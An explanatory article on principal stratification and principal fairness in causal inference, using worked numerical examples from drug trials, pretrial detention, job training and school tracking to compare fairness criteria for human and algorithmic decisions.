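# Principal stratification and principal fairness: judging decisions by how they would affect each person

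## Potential outcomes and the groups they define

Principal stratification is a method in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. It sorts people into groups by what would happen to them under each treatment or decision they might receive. One group might be jobseekers who would find work with training but not without it. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin named the method in 2002, with medical and social experiments in mind. Principal fairness uses the same groups to test for discrimination. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) proposed that people in the same group should be equally likely to receive a decision, such as detention before trial, whatever their race, sex or other protected attribute (a characteristic on which a decision should not discriminate).

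The method and the fairness test both rest on the idea of a potential outcome.

### One person, two outcomes

Suppose an employment office has to decide whether to give an applicant, Maria, a place on a training course. The decision D is 1 if she gets the place and 0 if she does not, and the outcome Y is 1 if she has a job a year later and 0 if she does not. Maria has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the place and Y(0) without it, and the framework treats both as facts about her whatever the office decides. If Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, the course would get her a job she would not otherwise have. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the effect of the decision on her.

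Her file will only ever contain one of the two. The outcome on record is

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0),

so giving her the place reveals Y(1) and ends any chance of seeing Y(0). Imbens and Angrist (1994) drew the usual consequence: since nobody observes both outcomes for the same individual, researchers have to compare different people. If Maria takes the course and finds work, the course may have helped her, or she may have been about to find a job anyway, and her file looks the same in both cases. An office that drew lots for places could estimate the average effect across all applicants. It still would not know which applicants the course had helped.

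The notation also relies on the assumption that Maria's outcome does not depend on who else gets a place, since only her own decision appears in the brackets of Y(1). Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, calls this assumption stability and notes that researchers very commonly make it. It can fail for job training. In a town with a fixed number of vacancies, a trained applicant may take a job that another applicant would otherwise have got. Maria then has a different Y(0) for each way of filling the course, rather than a single one.

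### Why grouping people by what happened afterwards misleads

Researchers often don't want an average over everyone. In a drug trial, for example, some patients never take the drug, and some die before anyone can measure their quality of life. Analyzing only the patients who took their pills, or only the survivors, can bias the comparison, because taking pills and surviving both happen after treatment starts, and the treatment may influence them. The remaining treated patients can be quite different from the remaining untreated ones.

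Placebos show how large the difference can be, because an inert pill should do no more for a person who takes every dose than for one who skips half. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes an earlier analysis of women on a placebo. Those who took less than 80% of their pills broke hips at twice the rate of those who took them more regularly, and died of any cause at about one and a half times the rate. Presumably the habits and health that go with taking pills regularly explain these gaps.

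A similar gap among placebo takers in the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, became a stock argument that researchers should never adjust for adherence and should trust only the comparison of everyone assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to the other. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, think this goes too far. They reweighted the placebo patients so that good and poor adherers resembled each other on recorded characteristics, and they argue that this kind of adjustment can be valid. They are right, provided that the records capture what distinguishes good adherers from poor ones. The adjustment addresses a separate question, which is what would happen if everyone adhered or if no one did.

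Frangakis and Rubin instead group people by the values that the later variable would take under each treatment. For survival, each patient has a pair of values, whether she would live if treated and whether she would live if untreated, and patients with the same pair form a principal stratum. The treatment a patient receives determines which of the two values researchers observe, but it does not change the pair, so her stratum can be treated like a characteristic she had when she enrolled, such as her age. Treated and untreated people in the same stratum are therefore comparable, and a difference between their outcomes is an effect of the treatment. The same method can group counties rather than people. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* groups American counties by how their air pollution would change if regulators found them in breach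 of federal limits.

The drawback is plain from Maria's case. Nobody sees both halves of a pair, so nobody can look up a person's stratum.

### People who do not follow their assignment

The first of the two classic applications predates the name. In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, a 1993 working paper published in a journal in 1996, Angrist, Imbens and Rubin consider experiments in which some people do not follow their assignment. They sort people by the treatment each would take under either assignment. Compliers take the treatment only if assigned to it, always-takers take it either way, never-takers go without it either way, and defiers take it only if not assigned to it.

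Angrist and colleagues used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate the effect of military service on mortality. The lottery number is the assignment and service is the treatment. A complier is a man who would serve if the lottery called him up but not otherwise. An always-taker would volunteer regardless of his number. A never-taker would not serve either way, perhaps because he had a medical exemption. A defier would serve only if he was not called up, and it is hard to imagine that many men were defiers.

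If there are no defiers, the effect of treatment on compliers can be calculated with simple arithmetic. EGAP's guide *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives an example in which 10% of the treatment group do not take the treatment and 10% of the control group obtain it anyway. Without defiers, everyone untreated in the treatment group must be a never-taker, and everyone treated in the control group must be an always-taker. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of types, apart from chance, so the population is 10% never-takers, 10% always-takers and 80% compliers.

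Now suppose that the average outcome is 40 points higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Assignment made no difference to what the always-takers and never-takers took. If it can affect the outcome only by way of the treatment (the "exclusion restriction"), it made no difference to their outcomes either, and the whole gap must come from the compliers:

40 = 0.8 × (complier effect) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0

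complier effect = 40 / 0.8 = 50.

Economists call this figure the local average treatment effect. It is the average effect on compliers. Of every 90 people in the treatment group who took the treatment, about 80 are compliers and 10 are always-takers, but nobody can tell from the data which are which.

Ruling out defiers made this possible. This is an example of monotonicity, the assumption that an assignment, treatment or decision never moves anyone in one of the two directions. Here it means that being assigned to treatment never makes a person less likely to take it. If 1 stands for taking the treatment and 0 for going without, each person has a pair of values (taken if assigned to treatment, taken if assigned to control). Monotonicity excludes the defiers, whose pair is (0, 1), and leaves three strata. Their shares add up to 100%, so there are two unknowns, and the experiment supplies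 two figures, the rate of treatment in each group. If defiers were included, there would be three unknowns and still only two figures.

If the assumption is false, the same formula can give an estimate with the wrong sign. de Chaisemartin (2017) points out that it then yields a weighted difference between the effects on compliers and defiers. In a made-up population, 30% are compliers, who would each gain 10 points from the treatment, and 10% are defiers, who would each gain 40. Assignment to treatment raises the average outcome by 3 points through the compliers, who start taking the treatment, and lowers it by 4 through the defiers, who stop. The net change is −1 point and the treatment rate rises by 20 percentage points, so the formula gives −1 / 0.2 = −5, even though every complier and defier would benefit from the treatment.

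Defiers are sometimes plausible in real data. Kowalski (2019), in *Counting Defiers*, revisited a well-known study of whether the sexes of a couple's first two children influence how many more they have. The estimated response was much larger when the analysis allowed for defiers, who here are couples with the less common preference. Kowalski later replaced that working paper with one on examples from health care, so the estimate deserves less weight than the general point that defiers can be plausible.

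### Outcomes cut short by death

The second classic case is harder because quality of life two years after treatment is undefined, rather than unrecorded, for a patient who has died by then. The same difficulty arises in studies of job training, where wages are undefined for people who have no job.

Rubin works through an invented trial, deliberately extreme, with this truth behind it:

| Stratum | Share of patients | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated | Effect on quality of life |
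|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | +200 |
| Survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | (dead) | undefined |
| Survive only if untreated | 20% | (dead) | 800 | undefined |
| Die either way | 20% | (dead) | (dead) | undefined |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%, and it adds 200 points for the only patients in whom a comparison makes sense. But the trial's investigators would compare the average scores of all survivors in each group. A third of the treated survivors come from the first row and two thirds from the second, so their average is (900 + 600 + 600) / 3 = 700. Half of the untreated survivors come from the first row and half from the third, so their average is 750. The investigators would conclude that the drug saves lives but leaves people 50 points worse off. The drug looks harmful largely because it kept some very sick patients alive, and their low scores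 bring down the treated average.

The figure of +200 is the survivor average causal effect, the effect among those who would survive under either treatment. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, also conclude that comparing observed survivors means comparing different types of patient. They use a different theory of causes, which lists the combinations of factors sufficient to keep a patient alive.

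The formula for the effect on compliers does not work here. It assumes that assignment has zero effect on people whose intermediate variable does not respond to it, but in this trial those people include the patients who would survive either way, and theirs is the effect we want to estimate. Rubin shows the result of using the formula anyway and scoring the dead as zero. The treated average becomes 420 and the untreated average 300, so the formula gives (420 − 300) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 600, which does not correspond to anything in the table.

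One can still assume monotonicity, which here means that the treatment never kills anyone. This removes the third row, so any untreated survivor would have to be a patient who survives either way. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes this assumption for a trial of telecare, where it is plausible that remote monitoring does not cause deaths. In Rubin's example, the assumption is false. With no assumptions, the trial's results are compatible with any survivor effect between −200 and +200. Adding monotonicity narrows the range to between −150 and 0, which excludes the true value.

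A covariate, a characteristic recorded before treatment, can solve the problem in this example. Rubin supposes that the investigators had measured quality of life at the outset and that it was close to 800, 500, 900 and 300 in the four strata, with little variation within each. The investigators could then identify almost every patient's stratum from the starting score and rebuild the whole table from the trial's results. Real covariates seldom separate people so cleanly, but they can still help estimate how likely a person is to belong to each stratum.

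### From the effect of a treatment to the fairness of a decision

In both classic cases, the strata come from something that happens between treatment assignment and a later outcome, such as taking a pill or staying alive, and the researcher wants the effect of the treatment on that outcome. Imai and Jiang instead form the strata from the outcome itself, as it would be under each decision: R = (Y(1), Y(0)). Each stratum's definition already includes the decision's effect on its members, so there is no effect left to estimate within a stratum and no later outcome to study. They study the decision itself, asking whether judges detain one racial group more often than another among people whom detention would affect in the same way.

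Potential outcomes are used here for the same reason as with survivors. Whether an arrestee commits a new offence depends partly on whether the judge detained him. An auditor who groups arrestees by whether they offended may therefore find racial gaps that reflect differences in the mix of people being compared, or miss gaps that exist.

Two possible decisions and two possible outcomes give four strata. Their names depend on what the decision does and on whether Y = 1 is a good or bad outcome.

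| R = (Y(1), Y(0)) | D = 1 grants a benefit, Y = 1 is a good outcome (training, a job) | D = 1 is detention, Y = 1 is a new offence |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | **Helped**: finds work only with training | **Backlash**: offends only if detained |
| (0, 1) | **Harmed**: finds work only without training | **Preventable**: offends only if released |
| (1, 1) | **Always succeeds**: finds work either way | **Risky**: offends either way |
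| (0, 0) | **Never succeeds**: finds no work either way | **Safe**: does not offend either way |

The pair (1, 0) can have opposite meanings in different settings. It describes people who would benefit from a training place, but also people whom detention would push into crime. Imai and Jiang call the risky stratum "dangerous".

A person's stratum is settled before the decision, but it may depend on their circumstances at the time, so the label is not a judgment of their character. Gonçalves and colleagues describe patients who would survive with or without treatment if they were under 60, and would die either way if they were older. An arrestee could likewise belong to the safe stratum while he has a job and somewhere to live, and to the preventable stratum a year later, after losing both.

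Imai and Jiang keep all four strata because, in the court data they had studied, detention did not rule out a new crime. If nobody could offend while detained, the risky and backlash strata would be empty, and every arrestee would be either preventable or safe.

Monotonicity also carries over, but its direction depends on the setting. For detention, the usual form is Y(1) ≤ Y(0), meaning that detaining a person never causes an offence that release would have avoided. The backlash stratum is then empty. For training, the natural form is Y(1) ≥ Y(0), which leaves the harmed stratum empty. Neither assumption is true by definition. For example, an applicant who spends six months in training may miss the one vacancy that would have suited her, which would place her in the harmed stratum.

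## Stating the fairness requirement for a particular decision

Under principal fairness, people whom a decision would affect alike should have the same chance of receiving it. If neither of two arrestees would commit a new offence whatever the judge did, for example, a difference in race should not change their chances of going home. Imai and Jiang write this as

Pr(D | R, A) = Pr(D | R).

The left side is the probability of a decision among people who share both a stratum R and a value of the protected attribute A. The right side is the probability among everyone in the stratum. When the two are equal, learning an arrestee's race does not help predict the decision once his stratum is known. With two racial groups and four strata, the probability of the judge's decision must be the same for both groups in all four strata.

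### Two groups of 500 arrestees

Imai and Jiang illustrate the definition with invented figures for two groups of 500 people:

| Stratum | Detained in Group A | Detained in Group B | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky (offends either way) | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% in both |
| Preventable (offends only if released) | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% in both |
| Backlash (offends only if detained) | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% in both |
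| Safe (does not offend either way) | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% in both |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 | 220 of 500 | 50% in A, 44% in B |

The rates match in every stratum, so the judge meets the requirement despite detaining more of Group A overall. That gap comes entirely from the make-up of the groups. Group A has more risky members and fewer safe ones:

Group A: (0.8 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.28) + (0.5 × 0.12) + (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.50

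Group B: (0.8 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.32) + (0.5 × 0.08) + (0.2 × 0.40) = 0.44

Suppose the judge tried to close the gap by detaining another 30 safe members of Group B. Both groups would then have an overall rate of 50%, but safe arrestees would face a 35% chance of detention in Group B and a 20% chance in Group A. The judge would now be in breach. (Other fairness criteria give different verdicts on the same figures.)

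*Bringing Causality into Fairness* (Imai, 2023) sets out a requirement that is easy to confuse with principal fairness. It reverses the comparison, so that people who receive the same decision should have the same mix of strata whatever their race. The judge in the table fails this requirement because 48% of the detained members of Group A are risky, against 36% in Group B. An auditor who starts from the people in jail and works out what they would have done is testing this reversed requirement rather than principal fairness.

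The requirement also applies only to rates. The judge detained 30 of the 150 safe people in Group A and released the other 120, and nothing in the definition explains why those 30 were detained rather than others. Imai and Jiang accept that principal fairness has no version for individuals and cannot guarantee that any two people are treated fairly relative to each other. They link it to the legal concept of disparate impact, which covers practices that harm one group more than others, rather than to disparate treatment.

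If the groups' rates in a stratum differ, the size of the gap measures the unfairness there. Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, subtract one group's rate from the other's, which also gives the direction of the gap. To handle several groups and graded decisions, such as increasing amounts of bail, Imai uses the largest difference between any two groups at any grade. This measure does not show which group fared worse.

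### Restating the requirement for a benefit

Suppose the decision is whether to give a jobseeker a training place. Among people who would find work only with training (the helped stratum), women and men should be equally likely to get a place. The same should hold among those who would find work only without training (the harmed stratum), those who would find work either way, and those who would not find work either way.

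Ichino and colleagues apply the requirement to Dutch primary school teachers, who advise on how demanding a secondary school track each pupil should enter. Their helped stratum is the pupils who would complete the harder track only if a teacher recommended it. A teacher is fair with respect to sex if she recommends the harder track to the same share of girls as boys in this stratum and in each of the others. That share may differ between strata.

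What a gap means for pupils depends on their stratum. A pupil who could complete the harder track gains from a recommendation, but one who would end up in the easier track regardless may only lose time in the harder track before a difficult switch. An immigrant pupil of the second kind does not benefit if teachers recommend the harder track more readily to immigrants.

The outcome also has to be defined more carefully for benefits than for detention, because it must make sense for people who are refused. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) use college admission as their example and define the outcome as whether an applicant graduates from any college. A rejected applicant may graduate elsewhere, so Y(0) can be 1. If they had counted only degrees from the college in question, Y(0) would be 0 for everyone, and an applicant who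 would have earned an equally good degree nearby would count as helped by admission.

The outcome is harder to define for loans. Repayment, the lender's natural choice, doesn't work because an applicant who never received a loan has nothing to repay. Y(0) is then undefined, like quality of life after death. One alternative is whether the applicant's household is up to date with its bills two years after the decision. The helped stratum would then contain households that would be behind on their bills only if they were refused the loan, and the harmed stratum those that would be behind only if they received it.

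### Which outcome?

Imai and Jiang warn that a decision rule can be fair for one outcome and unfair for another. Suppose that each of two groups has 100 arrestees, and nobody can offend or miss a court date while in jail. In each group, 40 people would offend if released, and the judge detains 20 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. The decisions are therefore fair with respect to new offences.

Suppose that the 40 potential offenders in Group A are also the 40 who would miss their court date. In Group B, the 40 who would miss court are all among the 60 who would not offend. The judge, who is not thinking about court dates, detains 8 of them. Among people who would miss court if released, the detention rate is therefore 50% in Group A and 20% in Group B.

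Courts are concerned with more than one outcome, and each outcome has its own strata. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a study of a risk score given to judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, covers three: failing to appear in court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The same person can be in the safe stratum for new violent crime and the preventable stratum for failing to appear.

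The study analyzes one outcome at a time. *Reply to the discussants of “Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making”* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) suggests analyzing the outcomes jointly in future. That would be difficult with only 1,891 cases, since three yes-or-no outcomes under two possible decisions produce 64 combinations. But separate audits are hard to interpret when judges must weigh all three risks. A gap for one outcome may result from legitimate attention to another, so it does not by itself prove discrimination.

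The recorded outcome may also differ from the outcome of interest. Police and court records generally show arrests and charges, and many offences lead to neither. If the police watch one group more closely, defining strata by rearrest will put people who would behave identically into different strata.

A made-up case shows how this can mislead. Two groups each contain 100 people who would offend only if released and 100 who would not offend either way. In each group, a judge detains 50 of the people who would offend and 20 of those who would not, which satisfies principal fairness. But the police would catch 60% of released offenders in Group A and only 30% in Group B, more or less at random.

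If an auditor defines strata by rearrest, the apparently safe people in Group A are the 100 who are truly safe plus 40 offenders whom the police would miss. The judge detained 40 of these 140, or 29%. Group B has 170 apparently safe people, and the judge detained 55 of them, or 32%. The auditor therefore finds a small bias against Group B that does not exist. If the judge had detained 25 of the truly safe people in Group A instead of 20, that group's rate would also have been 32%, and the auditor would have missed a real bias.

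### Which attribute, and compared with whom?

Whether a decision meets the requirement also depends on which protected attribute is chosen. In the Dutch study, after teachers had seen test scores, their advice differed by immigrant origin within strata but not significantly by sex. Some attributes also need a threshold. Ichino and colleagues count a pupil as having low socioeconomic status if household income is below the median, and a different threshold would change which children are in each group.

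Checking race and sex separately can miss unfairness to people defined by both. In a stratum with equal numbers of white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women, a judge might detain 40% of the white men and non-white women, and 20% of the white women and non-white men. The rate would be 30% for each race and each sex, so both checks would find no disparity, although non-white women would be twice as likely to be detained as white women. Checking all four groups would reveal this, but the groups are often too small. The Dane County study did not produce separate estimates for white and non-white women because it had too few female arrestees.

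One more choice is whether to compare everyone in a stratum or only people who are alike in some further respect. The definition at the start of this section is the marginal version. The conditional version adds a set of recorded characteristics, W:

Pr(D | R, W, A) = Pr(D | R, W).

Ichino and colleagues describe a situation in which the two versions disagree. Suppose that teachers pay no attention to whether a pupil is an immigrant but do favour pupils from richer homes. Among pupils in the helped stratum, say, they recommend the harder track to 60% of those from richer homes and 30% of those from poorer ones. If 80% of the immigrants and 40% of the natives in this stratum come from poorer homes, the rates are

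immigrants: (0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 36%

natives: (0.4 × 30%) + (0.6 × 60%) = 48%.

The teachers fail the marginal test by 12 points but pass the test conditional on family income. The reverse can also happen. In the race and sex example, the judge passes the marginal test for race but fails the test conditional on sex.

The pretrial study used the marginal version, and some of its discussants pointed out that an earlier draft of the principal fairness paper had considered the conditional version. Imai and colleagues replied that the choice of what to condition on "is not statistical" and is a matter for policy makers and society. That is reasonable, but the two versions suit different practical questions. A ministry that wants to know whether immigrant children are missing out on a track they could complete needs the marginal comparison, since 36% against 48% is a real disadvantage whatever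 causes it. If it then wants to know what teachers are doing wrong, the conditional comparison is more useful because it points to family income.

### What a decision-maker can get wrong and still pass

Principal fairness does not determine who should get the benefit. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that a college could satisfy it by admitting applicants at random, since every applicant would then have the same chance of admission, regardless of stratum or race.

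A decision-maker can satisfy principal fairness and still do much worse than a lottery. An employment office might give training places to 90% of the applicants who would find no work with or without training, and only 10% of those whom training would help. If the rates in these and all other strata are the same for women and men, the office is fair by this definition, even though it wastes most of its places.

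The judge in Imai and Jiang's table is not very effective either. The highest detention rate, 80%, is for people who would offend whether detained or not. The judge detains preventable and backlash arrestees at the same rate, although detaining a preventable arrestee stops an offence and detaining a backlash arrestee causes one. The judge detains 470 people, and the two groups commit 450 new offences. A judge who could see the strata and detained only the 300 preventable arrestees would reduce the number of offences to 250. That judge would be just as fair, because the detention rate for both groups would be 100% in that stratum and 0% in the rest. Nobody can see the strata, but the comparison shows that passing the fairness test is little evidence that the decisions are good.

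Some critics also think the requirement is too strict. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) objects to requiring equal rates even in strata that may have nothing to do with fairness. Its example is the risky stratum. It argues that releasing someone who will go on to offend is undesirable, so it does not matter whether the two groups have equal release rates there.

The example is unconvincing. Risky arrestees offend whether or not the judge detains them. If a judge detained 90% of the risky members of one race and 50% of the other, the first group would lose more liberty and the same people would still offend. There may still be reasons to detain such people, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* leaves the right policy for them open because it depends on factors such as the social cost of custody. None of those reasons obviously justifies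 different rates by race. The objection's general point is sounder. A gap among people who would benefit greatly from a decision is more serious than a gap among people it would barely affect, but principal fairness treats both simply as breaches.

### Strata shaped by past injustice

A more fundamental objection is that past disadvantage can shape the potential outcomes that determine a person's stratum before any decision is made. Poor schooling can leave a jobseeker unable to benefit from a course that would have helped her if she had learned more mathematics. If one group has had worse schools for generations, fewer of its members will be in the helped stratum, and equal treatment within strata will then give that group fewer places.

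Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for training, and none of them would find work without it. In Group A, the course would help 60 of the 100. In Group B, which had worse schools, it would help only 30. The office gives places to 80% of the applicants it could help and 10% of those it could not, in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Places for people whom the course helps | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
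| Places for people who find no work either way | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| Total places | 52 | 31 |
| In work afterwards | 48 | 24 |

The office passes, and a gap of 24 points in employment has opened between two groups that would otherwise have had none.

Giving the two groups equal numbers of places would not fix this. If Group B got another 21 places and the rate in its helped stratum stayed the same, all 21 would go to people whom the course cannot help, and no more people would find work. Giving places to all 30 people in Group B who would benefit would put six more of them in work. But the rates in the helped stratum would then be 100% in Group B and 80% in Group A, so this modest correction would breach principal fairness.

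Imai and Jiang concede a good part of the objection. They write that principal fairness may inherit historical biases, both through the potential outcomes and through the data that researchers use to estimate them. The remedy they suggest is to condition on the causes of the inequality, and they use a causal diagram of the pretrial case to explain how that could work. An arrow in such a diagram means that one variable directly affects another. Their arrows amount to the following:

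| Variable | What directly affects it |
|---|---|
| Parents' characteristics, including their social and economic position | Historical processes, such as slavery and the Jim Crow segregation laws |
| Arrestee's race | Parents' characteristics |
| Arrestee's own experiences | Historical processes, parents' characteristics, race |
| Stratum | Historical processes, parents' characteristics, own experiences |
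| Judge's decision | Historical processes, own experiences, race |
| New offence | Decision, stratum |

The diagram has no arrow from race to the stratum, so any association between them runs through history, parents and experience. Imai and Jiang say that one can take it as an axiom that belonging to a racial group does not make anyone inherently more dangerous. It follows that among arrestees with the same history, parental circumstances and experiences, the races have the same mix of strata. If a judge detains the races at the same rate within each stratum of these arrestees, their overall detention rates will also be equal. The gap between 50% and 44% in the earlier table could not arise among them, because neither group could have a larger share of risky members.

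Imai and Jiang say that identifying and measuring these historical factors is challenging in practice. They also warn that their result does not justify conditioning on whatever makes the groups look alike. A characteristic closely associated with race can serve as a proxy for it, and a judge who discriminates on the proxy can pass the conditional test.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of Group A and 10% of Group B live in poor districts, and that a judge detains 70% of safe arrestees from poor districts and 20% of safe arrestees from elsewhere. Within each kind of district, the two groups have identical detention rates, so a test conditional on neighbourhood would show no disparity. Overall, however, safe members of Group A have a 65% chance of detention and safe members of Group B a 25% chance.

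In the extreme case where W completely determines race, every comparison group contains people of only one race, so any decision rule passes. The history in Imai and Jiang's diagram comes close to determining race, since few white Americans have a family history of slavery and segregation to match that of a black arrestee. Conditioning on W also does not undo the injustice. It compares disadvantaged people of one race with equally disadvantaged people of another, and if one race has far more disadvantaged members, a judge who is harsh on disadvantaged people will still detain more people of that race. An auditor who reports a conditional result should therefore also report the marginal gap, so that readers can see how much of the difference the choice of W has removed.

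## Checking whether another fairness criterion gives a different verdict

The judge in Imai and Jiang's detention table satisfies principal fairness because the two groups have the same detention rate in every stratum. A court auditor could not see the strata, but she would know each arrestee's group, the judge's decision and whether a new offence followed. With only this information, she could test three popular fairness criteria, and the judge fails all of them.

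### What the court records show

The recorded counts are sums across the strata. In Group A, for instance, the 150 detainees who offended were made up of 120 risky arrestees and 30 backlash arrestees.

| | Group A, detained | Group A, released | Group B, detained | Group B, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New offence | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No new offence | 100 | 150 | 120 | 180 |

Overall parity requires the same detention rate in both groups: Pr(D | A) = Pr(D). Calibration requires that people who receive the same decision go on to offend at the same rate in both groups: Pr(Y | D, A) = Pr(Y | D). Accuracy requires that people with the same recorded outcome have the same detention rate in both groups: Pr(D | Y, A) = Pr(D | Y).

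These names are Imai and Jiang's. Overall parity is also called statistical or demographic parity, and accuracy is better known as equalized odds. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "separation" for accuracy and "sufficiency" for calibration. Calibration usually describes scores. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, it means that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of the outcome, no matter who receives the score. A judge's decision has only two values, so there are only two rates to compare.

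| Criterion | Rate to compare | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall parity | Detention, among everyone | 50% | 44% |
| Calibration | Offending, among the detained | 60% | 45% |
| Calibration | Offending, among the released | 40% | 36% |
| Accuracy | Detention, among offenders | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy | Detention, among non-offenders | 40% | 40% |

All the gaps, including the one in overall detention rates, come from the make-up of the groups. Calibration fails among the detained because only risky and backlash arrestees offend in detention, and Group A has 210 of them while Group B has 140. Among the released, each group has 100 offenders, but Group B has more non-offenders, most of them safe.

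The failure of accuracy takes more explaining, because the offenders come from three strata. Risky arrestees all offend, and the judge detains 80% of them. Backlash arrestees offend only if detained, so every backlash offender is in detention. Preventable arrestees offend only if released, so no preventable offender is. The detention rate among offenders is therefore an average of 80%, 100% and 0%, weighted by the shares of risky, backlash and preventable people among each group's offenders:

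Group A: (0.60 × 80%) + (0.12 × 100%) + (0.28 × 0%) = 60%

Group B: (0.50 × 80%) + (0.10 × 100%) + (0.40 × 0%) = 50%

The rates among non-offenders happen to be equal because of the figures chosen. This matters to an auditor who uses equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that checks only offenders or only non-offenders. She would pass this judge if she checked non-offenders but fail him if she checked offenders.

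Failing at least one of these criteria is normal. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. As Imai and Jiang summarize it, the news organization ProPublica objected that among people who were not rearrested, the tool had labelled black people risky far more often than white people. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that people labelled risky had similar rearrest rates in both races. Both statements can be true. Suppose that a tool flags 60% of future offenders and 20% of everyone else in each of two groups of 100, and that 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will offend. The tool satisfies equalized odds, but 75% of the people it flags in the first group offend (30 of 40), compared with 43% in the second (12 of 28). When offending rates differ, calibration and equalized odds can both hold only in very restrictive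 cases.

Principal fairness addresses the separate problem that the judge's decision partly determines the recorded outcome. This problem would remain even if the three criteria never conflicted.

### How a biased judge can pass

The records can also make a biased judge look fair. Suppose that nobody can offend in jail, and that each of two groups has 100 preventable and 100 safe arrestees. A judge decides as follows:

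| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable arrestees detained | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Safe arrestees detained | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Recorded offenders detained | 0 of 50 | 0 of 20 |
| Recorded non-offenders detained | 90 of 150 | 108 of 180 |

The last two rows give 0% and 60% in both groups, so the judge passes the accuracy test exactly. Yet he detains preventable members of Group B much more often than those of Group A, and safe members of Group A more often than those of Group B. The test doesn't detect this because a preventable arrestee in jail counts as a non-offender. The offender half of the test is useless here because the judge released every recorded offender. He would fail the other two criteria, since the overall detention rates are 45% for Group A and 54% for Group B, and 45% of the people released from Group A offend, against 22% from Group B.

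Observed outcomes can also make an accurate model look biased. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which teachers use a model to predict which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but only boys attend because the sessions clash with the girls' sports practice. Suppose there are 20 boys and 20 girls, 10 of each would fail without a tutor, and the model flags exactly those pupils. All 20 boys pass, including the 10 who were flagged, so the model's false alarm rate for boys appears to be 50%. Ten girls pass, none of them flagged, so the rate for girls is zero. The model therefore appears biased against boys, even though it correctly predicted which pupils would fail without a tutor.

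### Using only the outcome without intervention

Coston and colleagues' remedy is to replace the recorded outcome with the outcome that would follow if nobody intervened. For a judge's decision, this criterion, counterfactual equalized odds, is

Pr(D | Y(0), A) = Pr(D | Y(0)).

The detention rate should be the same in both groups among people who would offend if released, and also among people who would not. This criterion gives the right verdict in the tutoring example, because the model flags every pupil who would fail without a tutor and nobody else, among both boys and girls.

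Coston and colleagues also show by simulation that correcting the wrong error rates can do harm. They simulated 100,000 people in two groups and a treatment that cut the risk of a bad outcome by 90%. In one group 71% received the treatment, and in the other 40%. The initial risk score predicted what would happen without treatment equally well for both groups. Among people who would have had the bad outcome untreated, the score fell short of 1 by an average of 0.50 in each group. They then applied a standard correction that equalizes error rates measured against recorded outcomes. The average shortfall rose to 0.58 in the group with more treatment and 0.64 in the other, so the corrected score understated risk most for the group that was already getting less help.

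The judge in the detention table fails this criterion too. In Group A, 290 people would offend if released (150 risky and 140 preventable), and the judge detains 190 of them, or 66%. In Group B, the judge detains 160 of the 260 such people, or 62%. The rates again differ because of the groups' composition. Risky people, whom the judge detains most often, make up 52% of the 290 in Group A but only 38% of the 260 in Group B.

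If Y(1) is the same for everyone, the criterion is equivalent to principal fairness. For example, when nobody can offend in jail, each value of Y(0) corresponds to exactly one stratum. Imai and Jiang point out that this condition differs from monotonicity. Monotonicity would remove the backlash stratum, but the group that would offend if released would still include both risky and preventable people, and the comparison of 19/29 with 16/26 would not change.

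More generally, principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if, among people with the same Y(0), Y(1) is unrelated to the protected attribute. In the detention case, this means risky people make up the same share of would-be offenders in both groups, and backlash people make up the same share of everyone else. The two groups' rates are then averages of the same numbers with the same weights.

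The reverse does not follow. Suppose each group has 50 risky and 50 preventable arrestees, and the judge detains 40 risky and 20 preventable people in Group A but 20 risky and 40 preventable people in Group B. The detention rate is 60% in both groups, so the judge passes this half of counterfactual equalized odds. But detention prevents 20 offences in Group A and 40 in Group B. The other detainees, 40 in Group A and 20 in Group B, are jailed without any effect on whether they offend.

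Which criterion is better depends on what is being audited. Coston and colleagues had in mind tools that find the riskiest cases, such as children who would be in danger if nobody investigated a call to a welfare hotline. Such a tool should measure risk without intervention, so conditioning on Y(0) makes sense. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) adds that many of these tools do not produce a separate score for what would happen after an intervention. A judge who detains someone, however, has intervened, so an audit of that decision should take the effect of detention into account.

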